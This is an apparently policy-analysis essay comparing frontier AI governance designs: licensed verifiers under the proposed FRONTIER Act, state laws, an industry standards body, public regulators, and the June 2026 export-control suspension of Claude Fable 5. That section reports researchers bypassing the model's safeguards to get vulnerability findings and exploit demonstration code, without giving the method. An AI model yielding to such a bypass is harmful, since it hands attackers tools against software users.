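The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time. It would assess whether safeguards are strong enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its "catastrophic risk". The bill defines that term as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of conduct, such as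 helping to make a weapon or escaping the developer's control.

Applying this standard takes more than technical skill. Suppose a model is expected to save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up medical research, but might help someone carry out an attack that kills 100,000. If the chance of the attack is one in 1,000 a year, it would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, a tenth of the number of lives saved. If the chance is one in 50, the average rises to 2,000, twice the number saved. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions. They might also disagree about whether a life saved by medicine should offset a life lost in an attack.

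A developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will respond to the recommended corrections. The verifier then has a week to say whether the response is adequate, and the Under Secretary receives this opinion. Fines of up to $1 million a day apply if the developer refuses access, misses these steps or misrepresents what it has done. The listed fines don't directly punish inadequate safeguards, so a developer that responded on time but fixed nothing might pay no fine unless the Under Secretary's regulations made the corrections compulsory.

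The bill is much stricter in an emergency. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, which could mean stopping a training run. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

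The verifier could therefore certify, but it would need the government to forbid anything. Most of the bill's measures against an uncooperative developer also apply only when a catastrophe is imminent. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that developed and championed this model of verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems early.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if it loses its independence, if its methods become obsolete, or if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the verifier could keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, would review the market every year, including the number of licensed verifiers and threats to their independence.

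The bill would make it much harder for victims of a catastrophe to hold a verifier to account. They could sue only over death or serious injury, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The sponsors may have feared that nobody would take the job if one disaster could bankrupt the firm. Ball's plan would instead protect certified developers from some lawsuits. The main reason Ball gives for developers to avoid a lax verifier is that they would lose this protection if the verifier lost its licence. Under the bill, they would have no such protection to lose and would only have to find another verifier.

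The Under Secretary could raise the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as large training runs become common, but couldn't lower it if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

### What the states have enacted

The states have moved faster than Congress, but mostly with weaker rules. California's SB 813 began in 2025 close to Ball's plan. Under that version, the state attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would have given developers some protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage.

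Under the more modest version signed in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate verifiers that can show expertise, independence and documented methods, but developers don't have to use them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes this version and lists no legal benefit for developers that use a designated verifier. Designation may still help a verifier win customers, and a developer's customers or insurer could ask for a designated verifier's report.

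| Measure | Who must do what | Who approves the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Very large frontier developers must retain a verifier, which reports at least every six months | US Department of Commerce |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | Would-be verifiers must obtain a designation by 2028; developers need not hire one | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 | Government Operations Agency keeps the register |
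| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Large frontier developers must undergo an annual outside audit covering catastrophic risk, from 2028 | No named agency; auditors must be competent and financially independent of developers |

Of the state laws that Kalkar and colleagues describe, only the one in Illinois requires frontier developers to undergo outside assessment. But it names no agency to decide in advance which auditors qualify, so it lacks the public licensing that makes the federal design attractive. California's law has an agency to approve verifiers but does not require developers to hire them. Connecticut is trying something between Ball's voluntary scheme and California's law. It will approve up to five verifiers in a pilot, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases.

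### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can choose among licensed verifiers, so a verifier has a reason to be lenient to keep its clients. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose customers could switch agencies if they didn't like a rating. They also report that AI developers limit what evaluators can see.

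The bill's defenders can reply that it addresses some of this. A verifier must disclose its funding, a signed report must state any limits on the verifier's access, and the government can order a further assessment to check the findings. These provisions would help expose gross leniency, but would probably do less about small favours, such as accepting a company's optimistic estimate of a risk that nobody can measure.

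Kalkar and colleagues propose that developers should not choose their own verifiers. A law would require companies to pay into a common fund in advance, with fees based on the size and complexity of the work. An oversight body would decide which verifiers were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign one to each company and pay it from the fund. Neither companies nor verifiers would help govern the administrator. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests and incident response, which neither the funders nor the original verifier could veto.

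This way of raising money has precedents. Public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the review of their medicines by the US Food and Drug Administration. Kalkar and colleagues' fund would reduce competition for clients, which Ball and Fathom count on to improve verifiers' methods. The administrator could still reward good work with more assignments, but only if someone could judge which work was good.

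Evaluators could still share AI companies' outlook even if they were funded separately. Kalkar and colleagues say the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies hire. They cite research warning of a "monoculture", in which evaluators and company employees share social networks and ideas about which AI risks matter. They see embedded evaluators as an early sign of capture, because the developer sets the terms. Their remedies include barring verifiers from selling advice to the companies they assess, and barring staff from assessing companies in which they own shares. They also suggest testing evaluators with simulated cases hidden among their ordinary work.

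These proposals would help nonprofits such as METR as well as commercial firms, though a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret might struggle to get a licence. Kalkar and colleagues also think legislators, rather than verifiers, should decide which risks call for regulation. They want verification to cover everyday uses such as screening job applicants, because laws that cover only catastrophic risks leave most people who use or encounter AI without useful evidence. All four belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they have a professional interest in a larger market for evaluation. This doesn't weaken their point about who should choose the verifier.

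Supporters of licensed verifiers also point to public opinion. In a Fathom survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop safeguards for AI, and 67% had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. The survey is evidence of perceived legitimacy, but Fathom promotes the model and has employed Ball as a consultant. The law that would create licensed verifiers would give them a stronger claim to legitimacy, since a voter could trace a verifier's authority through the Under Secretary to Congress.

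### Whether the tests are ready

Licensing a verifier does not give it a reliable test if nobody has invented one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its audits and risk evaluations rely on "methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act faces a similar difficulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

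*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is more hopeful about building a profession, but finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous verification that could withstand deception. These labels could stop a company from presenting a brief review as a full examination, but they wouldn't make the most demanding level achievable.

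Ball and Fathom argue for licensing several verifiers because testing is still immature. If Congress wrote today's tests into law, companies might still be passing them after researchers had found better ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball has been a fellow, likes the FRONTIER Act partly because it leaves detailed technical standards out of the statute. According to a 2026 commentary in Fortune, mandatory verification would also attract engineers and security researchers to work outside the AI companies. Insurers might then rely on verifiers' reports to price catastrophic risks, which is difficult today.

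This reply works well for frequent problems. The government can compare verifiers by checking whether one catches weaknesses in monitoring systems that another misses. Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are too rare for a clean record to show which verifier is better.

Under the bill, very large developers would have to retain a verifier within a year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one able to take on work. If no applicant had an adequate plan, that one-year period would never begin. An official under pressure to get the system running might then approve an inadequate plan.

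Some critics want the government to examine developers itself. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants government examiners to test models and inspect safety practices from the outset, perhaps with help from licensed verifiers later. Only the government would impose binding consequences under its plan. The FRONTIER Act already reserves fines and emergency orders for the government and the courts, so the two sides disagree mainly about who should examine developers.

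The government would still have to pay to build expertise if it used private verifiers, because someone has to judge the verifiers' plans. Third Way, a centrist think tank, considers both licensed verifiers and direct testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It concludes that either approach needs a properly funded centre, and that the centre's present budget of $15 million is too small to assess models systematically.

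### A standards body run by the companies

The usual model for an industry-run body is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, but a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, must approve most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. A broker who thinks a rule is unfair can therefore complain to a public body.

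The AI industry has the Frontier Model Forum, where leading developers work out shared safety practices, but the forum doesn't license anyone to build a model. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious standards body, and plans for a Standards Authority for Frontier AI followed. The plan no longer included federal oversight when the companies and the White House reached an agreement in September.

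President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord and called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

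Oversight probably dropped out partly for legal reasons. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power over FINRA by statute. It had passed no such statute for AI, and an agreement signed at the White House couldn't substitute for one. Trump's overseer might embarrass a company that broke its promises, but the accord gives that person no power to revoke a licence or impose a fine.

The case for a company-run body is mostly practical. It can start work without waiting for Congress, and its members already have the models, the engineers and the records of past failures. It might also ease the race between developers, since each could accept a costly safeguard knowing that its main rivals had promised to do the same. Companies that join freely also consent to the rules, unlike developers held to the rules of a nonprofit whose advice they never sought.

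That consent covers only the members, so a rival outside the body could ignore its rules. Nvidia, which signed the accord, and other suppliers could extend the rules to outsiders by selling chips only to companies that followed them, but membership would then hardly be voluntary. The accord's reported terms include no such restriction, and competition law might forbid one.

The body's independence is an even more obvious problem. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says that proposals modelled on FINRA assume industry funding and so raise immediate concerns about incentives. It also asks whether a new body would have guaranteed access to frontier systems or would need each company's permission. An examiner who needs permission can't easily find what a company wants to hide. Kalkar and colleagues call the accord self-regulation and fear that it will degrade independent verification.

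The council treats such questions as requirements for designing the body well, not as a reason to delay. Companies could, for example, put several years of funding into an irrevocable trust. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust began with $130 million for six years, and separate trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends early. Meta has still had to add money from time to time, so the board depends on the company in the long run.

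A company-run body could become more legitimate if Congress put a public agency above it, with power to reject its rules and hear appeals. Until then, its members would be in much the same position as developers with voluntary safety policies.

### Where the plans stood in early December 2026

Neither design had become federal law. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee, and its sponsors were changing one of its most disputed parts. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's July summary listed the Illinois audit law among the bill's targets. On 19 November she released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The text of that version hadn't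 appeared by 29 November.

A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 has to start again. Democrats had just won both chambers, with a House majority of at least 259 to 173 according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that Lieu, a California Democrat who will join the House leadership, was drafting his own bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but thought divided government made their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

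The Standards Authority's position was less clear. Reports that it had formally launched in October came from a news aggregator and remained unconfirmed.

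## The case for elected lawmakers and public regulators

Licensed verifiers would get their authority from Congress, and a standards body run by AI companies would have little right to bind outsiders until a public agency could overrule it. Defenders of elected government think every private rule-maker depends on government for its authority in much the same way. They say nonprofits, verifiers and industry bodies may draft rules, run tests and give advice, but only lawmakers whom voters can remove should make rules that bind everyone.

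### Why a compute limit calls for a vote

A limit on training compute moves risk from some people to others. If a limit delayed a cancer drug by two years but slightly reduced the chance of a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity, everybody would be better protected, but patients who needed the drug would be harmed by the delay. Research alone can't determine whether that trade is worth making. Supporters of public regulation therefore argue that the people who will bear the risks should authorise whoever decides.

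A single election gives little protection against a bad limit. The argument therefore also requires published reasons, an independent court that can strike down an unlawful limit, and regular chances for voters to replace the people responsible. Without published reasons, a developer can't tell whether a limit rests on evidence or on a rival's lobbying. A conscientious nonprofit could publish its reasons and set up an appeals panel, but letting the public vote out its directors would make it a very different organisation.

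A legislature can also bind a developer that refuses to sign a voluntary agreement, and a regulator can compel developers to hand over documents that METR can only request. These powers make a bad public rule harder to escape than a bad private one, so the more power a rule-maker has, the more important it is that courts and voters can check it.

### Four laws compared

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of AI and has a chapter on general-purpose models. California's SB 53 has applied to frontier developers since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Australia so far has only a plan, which its ministers announced on 10 November 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

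| | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Australian plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Parliament and national ministers; the Commission can adjust the compute threshold unless either objects | State legislature and governor | State legislature and governor; a state office can add detailed rules | Parliament, if it passes a bill |
| Who can appeal | A developer can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice | A developer can defend itself in court before any fine, then appeal | As in California | Not announced |
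| Who enforces | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services oversees developers | A new regulator, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | "Significant penalties", amount undecided |

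Elected politicians make the main decision in both the EU and California, but they delegate different amounts of power. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold itself, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The European method should keep up better with falling compute costs, but it also puts the decision further from voters. They don't elect the Commission directly, although the European Parliament approves its members and can dismiss them as a body.

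California and New York give developers more protection before they have to pay anything. The state's elected attorney general must first persuade a judge that the developer broke the law. The Commission investigates and imposes the fine itself, though the court can later cancel or change it.

Ordinary people benefit much less from these appeals than developers do. Neither state law gives a resident the right to sue because a company's safety plan is poor. In the EU, an outsider who asks a court to annul a Commission decision generally has to show that the decision affects them directly and individually, which few people could do for a model with millions of users. Someone who thinks a regulator has been too lenient can complain, campaign or vote, but will rarely get a hearing in court.

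The penalties differ far more than the procedures do. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the European maximum would be €300 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is less than that company would take in in an hour.

The state laws also leave much to the companies. According to *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026), California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. The developer decides what the framework contains, so elected lawmakers haven't decided how much risk the public should accept, even though that decision supposedly needs a vote. The AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine it for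 refusing.

Australia could end up closer to the European approach. Under its plan, frontier companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents quickly, publish safety frameworks and adapt to new standards. Piper Alderman points out that the government hasn't said which companies the rules will cover, whether coverage will depend partly on compute, or what independent evaluation will involve. These choices will affect how much power the regulator has.

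### A more direct say

Elections give voters only crude control over compute thresholds. A voter who likes a candidate's tax policy but dislikes her views on training runs cannot vote on the two separately. Several writers want the public to take part more directly.

Anthropic trains its models to follow written principles that it calls a constitution. In *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), Abiri thinks that this makes a model's values easier to inspect, but that a company can't give the principles democratic legitimacy by writing them itself. He proposes that citizens deliberate on the principles. "AI courts" would then decide difficult cases, and developers would use the rulings as training examples.

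Abiri's proposal concerns how models behave, and citizens would struggle to choose between a threshold of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. It would be more sensible to ask them how much delay they would accept for a given reduction in danger. Experts could then turn the answer into a threshold and publish their reasoning, and a legislature could still reject the result.

Citizens' assemblies are one way to ask the public. Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, objects in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that technology leaders keep saying "we" must decide AI's future without giving most people a part in it. She has long argued for assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, who would debate a question together and reach a democratically legitimate conclusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* notes that such ideas have inspired AI companies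 to fund research on democracy. Some assemblies already exist, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels, which advise officials but don't make law. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* describes them as ways to channel public input into policy.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, are wary of public participation that a company controls. Anthropic once recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its model. In exercises like this, the company chooses the questions and can decide which answers are practical. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews with AI practitioners suggesting that commercial labs usually seek quick comments on narrow matters and seldom ask the public what to build.

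According to the Institute for Human Rights and Business's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), residents near data centres often make a similar complaint that companies consulted them but didn't really listen. Public bodies can also fail to listen. *Regulating AI without the people* argues that EU policies lack clear guidelines for involving civil society, so an elected parliament doesn't guarantee that the people most affected are heard.

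Cohen and Suzor's remedy is contestability: the public can challenge decisions that don't serve its interests, and those in charge have to respond. They think this requires that people can organise, that power is divided, and that the public has information from sources other than the organisation it is challenging. To challenge a compute limit, small developers or patients' groups would need enough money and expertise. Somebody other than whoever set the limit would have to hear the challenge, and the challengers would need independent evidence on whether training compute indicates danger. Safety nonprofits could supply some of that evidence. This role suits them better than writing the limit, because they don't need a mandate to be useful critics.

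In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) says any arrangement must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. A citizens' assembly could easily meet the first two requirements and still fail the third, because its members serve for only a few weekends and voters cannot remove them. Assemblies therefore seem better suited to advising a legislature than to replacing one.

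### What the polls show

Austin cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation of AI and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction to put safeguards in place. She also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

These are large majorities, but it isn't clear what they support. Austin doesn't give the Journal's questions or describe its sample. The pause she describes covers data centres as well as AI development, so some of its supporters may have been thinking about their electricity bills. The wording she quotes from the Quinnipiac poll mentions slower AI development as a downside but not slower medical research, and a question that included both might have had a different result.

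The polls also don't show who should write the rules. Someone who wants federal regulation may be happy for Congress to license private verifiers, and Fathom's survey found that most Americans trusted independent experts to develop safeguards. Polls measure perceived legitimacy. They give elected lawmakers a good reason to act and make it harder for them to claim that the public wants AI left alone.

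### Stalled and weakened laws

By early December 2026, Congress hadn't enacted a general law on frontier AI. In *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, MacCleery (2026) blames the industry's political power, rejecting the usual explanation that the technology is too fast and complicated for lawmakers. MacCleery has spent 25 years campaigning for safety rules in several industries. She cites a New York Times analysis which found that 300 billionaires and their immediate families supplied 19% of all contributions in the 2024 federal elections.

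Her main example is Colorado's AI Act, the first comprehensive state law on AI. She says its duty of care, ban on algorithmic discrimination and required impact assessments were all removed after more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked against them. In the same month, March 2026, the White House urged Congress to override state AI laws and not to create a new regulator.

New York's law also became weaker before enactment. The legislature's version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After technology companies lobbied against the bill, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines by 90%. Lobbying may not have been the only reason, since Hochul also wanted New York's rules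 to resemble California's, and a state might reasonably avoid imposing conflicting duties on the same companies.

This evidence seriously weakens the claim that legislation expresses the will of the voters. But it gives only limited support to private rule-making, because the companies that lobby legislatures would also pay for an industry standards body, and they already decide what METR may see. When Hochul weakened the New York bill, voters could at least compare the two versions and knew whom to blame.

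Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. An Australian parliamentary committee sent the prime minister its early advice on 12 October 2026. Less than a month later, the government announced a plan whose six duties all reflect the committee's recommendations. But ministers were also responding to an accident in which OpenAI agents infiltrated a government health website, and safety researchers say law usually follows accidents. The plan will also take time to become law.

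### How the US government suspended Claude Fable 5

An executive branch can act much faster than a legislature. In June 2026, the US government effectively took a leading AI model off the market within hours, using a law that Congress had passed for other purposes.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what led to this. On 9 June it released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' report.

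On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people inside the United States and its own employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

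Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The method was familiar from rules on compute, but Lutnick applied it to people using a model over the internet. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law.

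He cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the same law, section 744.22(b), allows the department to require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

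The second ground fits poorly with an order that covered a Canadian accountant as well as a Russian spy. The more basic difficulty is whether using a model counts as an export. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department had said in three advisory opinions that remote access to software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

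Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against the department's likely reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on a large number of Fable's answers. It points out that the regulations exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from one category of controlled export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the original source code from it. The essay concludes that the order's legal basis was "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was somewhat more favourable. Before Lutnick's letter became public, he thought export control law offered a plausible framework, depending on what the government was trying to control.

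The two sides also disagreed about the danger. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks claimed that the bypass could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in June that the government had described only one limited method, and only verbally (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*). It later reported that every model it tested, including several weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter.

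Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that customers would regain access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests. The company said the classifier stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick said Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick and Anthropic negotiated these terms in private.

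No court ruled on the order, so the next commerce secretary could still use Lutnick's legal theory. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said that the government had assessed the risks itself, and mentioned that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such work. Anthropic says that researchers from the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.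 Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the centre's view changed or whether Lutnick gave it much weight.

Lutnick's authority came indirectly from voters, through the president who appointed him and the Senate that confirmed him. But Anthropic's customers had almost none of the other protections that public authority is supposed to provide. The government published no criteria or reasons, and the only appeal was a lawsuit that would have taken longer than the suspension. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were increasingly making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

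Anthropic did not object to the power itself. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Atlantic Council suggests what such a process might contain. The government would publish its criteria for restricting a model and put its evidence in a written finding, which Congress would see within 48 hours. A company could appeal, and an emergency order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it. These rules would still have let Lutnick act quickly. He would first have had to find, in writing, that the model was causing broad and ongoing harm. (The emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act have a similar structure, with hearings and time limits.)

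### A regulator that works for the president

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, doubts that a new federal regulator would be any more independent than Lutnick. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. Since that decision, he writes, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House. Senator Bernie Sanders, Senator John Thune and the Treasury have proposed quite different plans for overseeing AI, but each plan leaves oversight to an official whom the president can fire at will.

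Events in the autumn of 2026 support his worry. Austin reports that President Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against AI companies that tried to slow development. The morning after the companies signed the White House accord, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed that his agency was investigating several of them. Days later, Trump appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relationship with the same companies. A regulator in this position might well punish a developer for being too cautious. A compute limit it enforced could also fall harder on companies the president disliked. Some observers suspected this kind of unequal treatment in the Fable 5 case because the Pentagon was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic.

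But independence from the president also means some independence from voters. A nonprofit whose board chooses its own members is very independent of voters, which critics call an accountability problem. Supporters of presidential control can say that the public at least knows whom to blame for a bad decision and can elect someone else. This is a fair point about broad policy, such as whether to limit compute at all. It is much weaker when an official judges one company's model, because a president could use such a decision to reward a friend, and few people would choose a president based on that decision.

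Gadinis would rather have an independent board write safety standards and auditors check that companies follow them. His example is the private board that writes international accounting standards, which more than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use. The example supports private drafting, but public authorities made those standards compulsory, and someone with a mandate would have to do the same for AI.

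His criticism also applies less well outside the federal government. The president can't dismiss California's attorney general or a European commissioner. Even in Washington, a president who can fire an official can't rewrite a statute. If Congress set the criteria, required published findings and let courts review them promptly, a loyal regulator would have less room to play favourites. The regulator could still decline to enforce the law, and courts are usually reluctant to order an agency to act.

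### People who have no vote

The Fable 5 order targeted foreigners, who could not vote for or against the government that issued it. It angered Europeans, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute, and interrupted the work of people using the models to defend computer systems. An American compute limit could similarly slow research in hospitals abroad. Deciding against a limit could also harm people abroad, if a model trained in the United States helped someone attack their power grid.

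Other governments can protect their residents to some extent by setting conditions for doing business. The AI Act applies to companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based, and Australia's plan would cover every frontier company that wants to operate there. Companies have a strong reason to meet such conditions when the market is large. The conditions are less useful against a developer that never sells in the country, and neither the EU nor Australia can send an inspector to stop a training run in Texas. Developers may leave smaller and poorer countries rather than comply.

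The November 2026 "Paris call for AI safety and security" is an attempt to deal with some of this. President Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants on 9 November, and the declaration they produced recognises that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact". BetaKit lists the signatories as the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere.

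Its most relevant promise is that the governments will clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, to protect victims and give companies legal certainty (ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026)). If they follow through, someone in Oslo might be able to recover damages for harm that a French company's model caused. The participants also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository, which would give people everywhere some of the independent information that Cohen and Suzor think they need.

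The call doesn't give anyone abroad a vote on another country's rules or a right to appeal against them. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué mentions no timetable or sanctions. The US Treasury secretary attended, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. Sierra Leone also took part but isn't on BetaKit's list of signatories.

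The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a proposal to link local public deliberation to global meetings, which would go a little further towards representation. People without a vote in the United States could then put their concerns to its officials, though the officials could still ignore them. Britain wants to make AI prominent at the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027. The United States and China are both members, so an agreement there could cover the developers that the Paris call leaves out.

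## When a voluntary rule becomes compulsory

Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris call without penalty. Defenders of private rule-making say private rules also bind only those who accept them. Critics reply that a developer with nowhere else to buy computing power has no choice, and Lazar likewise thinks consent counts only if there was a reasonable alternative. A private rule can become compulsory in this way when a donor makes it a condition of free compute, a provider writes it into a contract, insurers or customers insist on it, or a legislature copies it into law.

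### Conditions on donated compute

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, lends researchers free time on a cluster of 256 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Its *New Project Approval Form* restricts them to safety projects that its staff have approved in advance. Work that improves a model's general capabilities is out of scope, even if it also makes the model safer. To keep their access, researchers must report their progress up to three times a year, and anyone who runs an unapproved project faces temporary or permanent suspension. The published rules include no appeal, whereas UC Davis' *Acceptable Use Policy* for its research computers names an arbiter for questionable uses.

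These conditions give the Center's staff some power over what gets studied, because safety and capability are hard to separate. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as either, and a researcher who disagrees with the staff's decision has nobody else to ask.

The cluster probably still runs, but it is largely closed to newcomers. The Center has stopped taking applications, according to its form, *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*. It had previously limited new outside users to researchers with AI safety grants from Schmidt Sciences, according to an earlier version of its *Compute Cluster* page. Its *Getting Started* guide was still online at the end of July 2026, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that existing users had access then.

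A researcher who refuses the Center's terms loses some free computing. Renting eight A100s for four weeks would cost about $11,000 at $2 per chip per hour. A professor with a grant could probably find that money, but a doctoral student might not. American academics can also apply to ACCESS, a shared research-computing programme with its own *Acceptable Use* terms. The Center's rules can't constrain a frontier developer, because the Center's 256 chips, running at full speed, would need about forty years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

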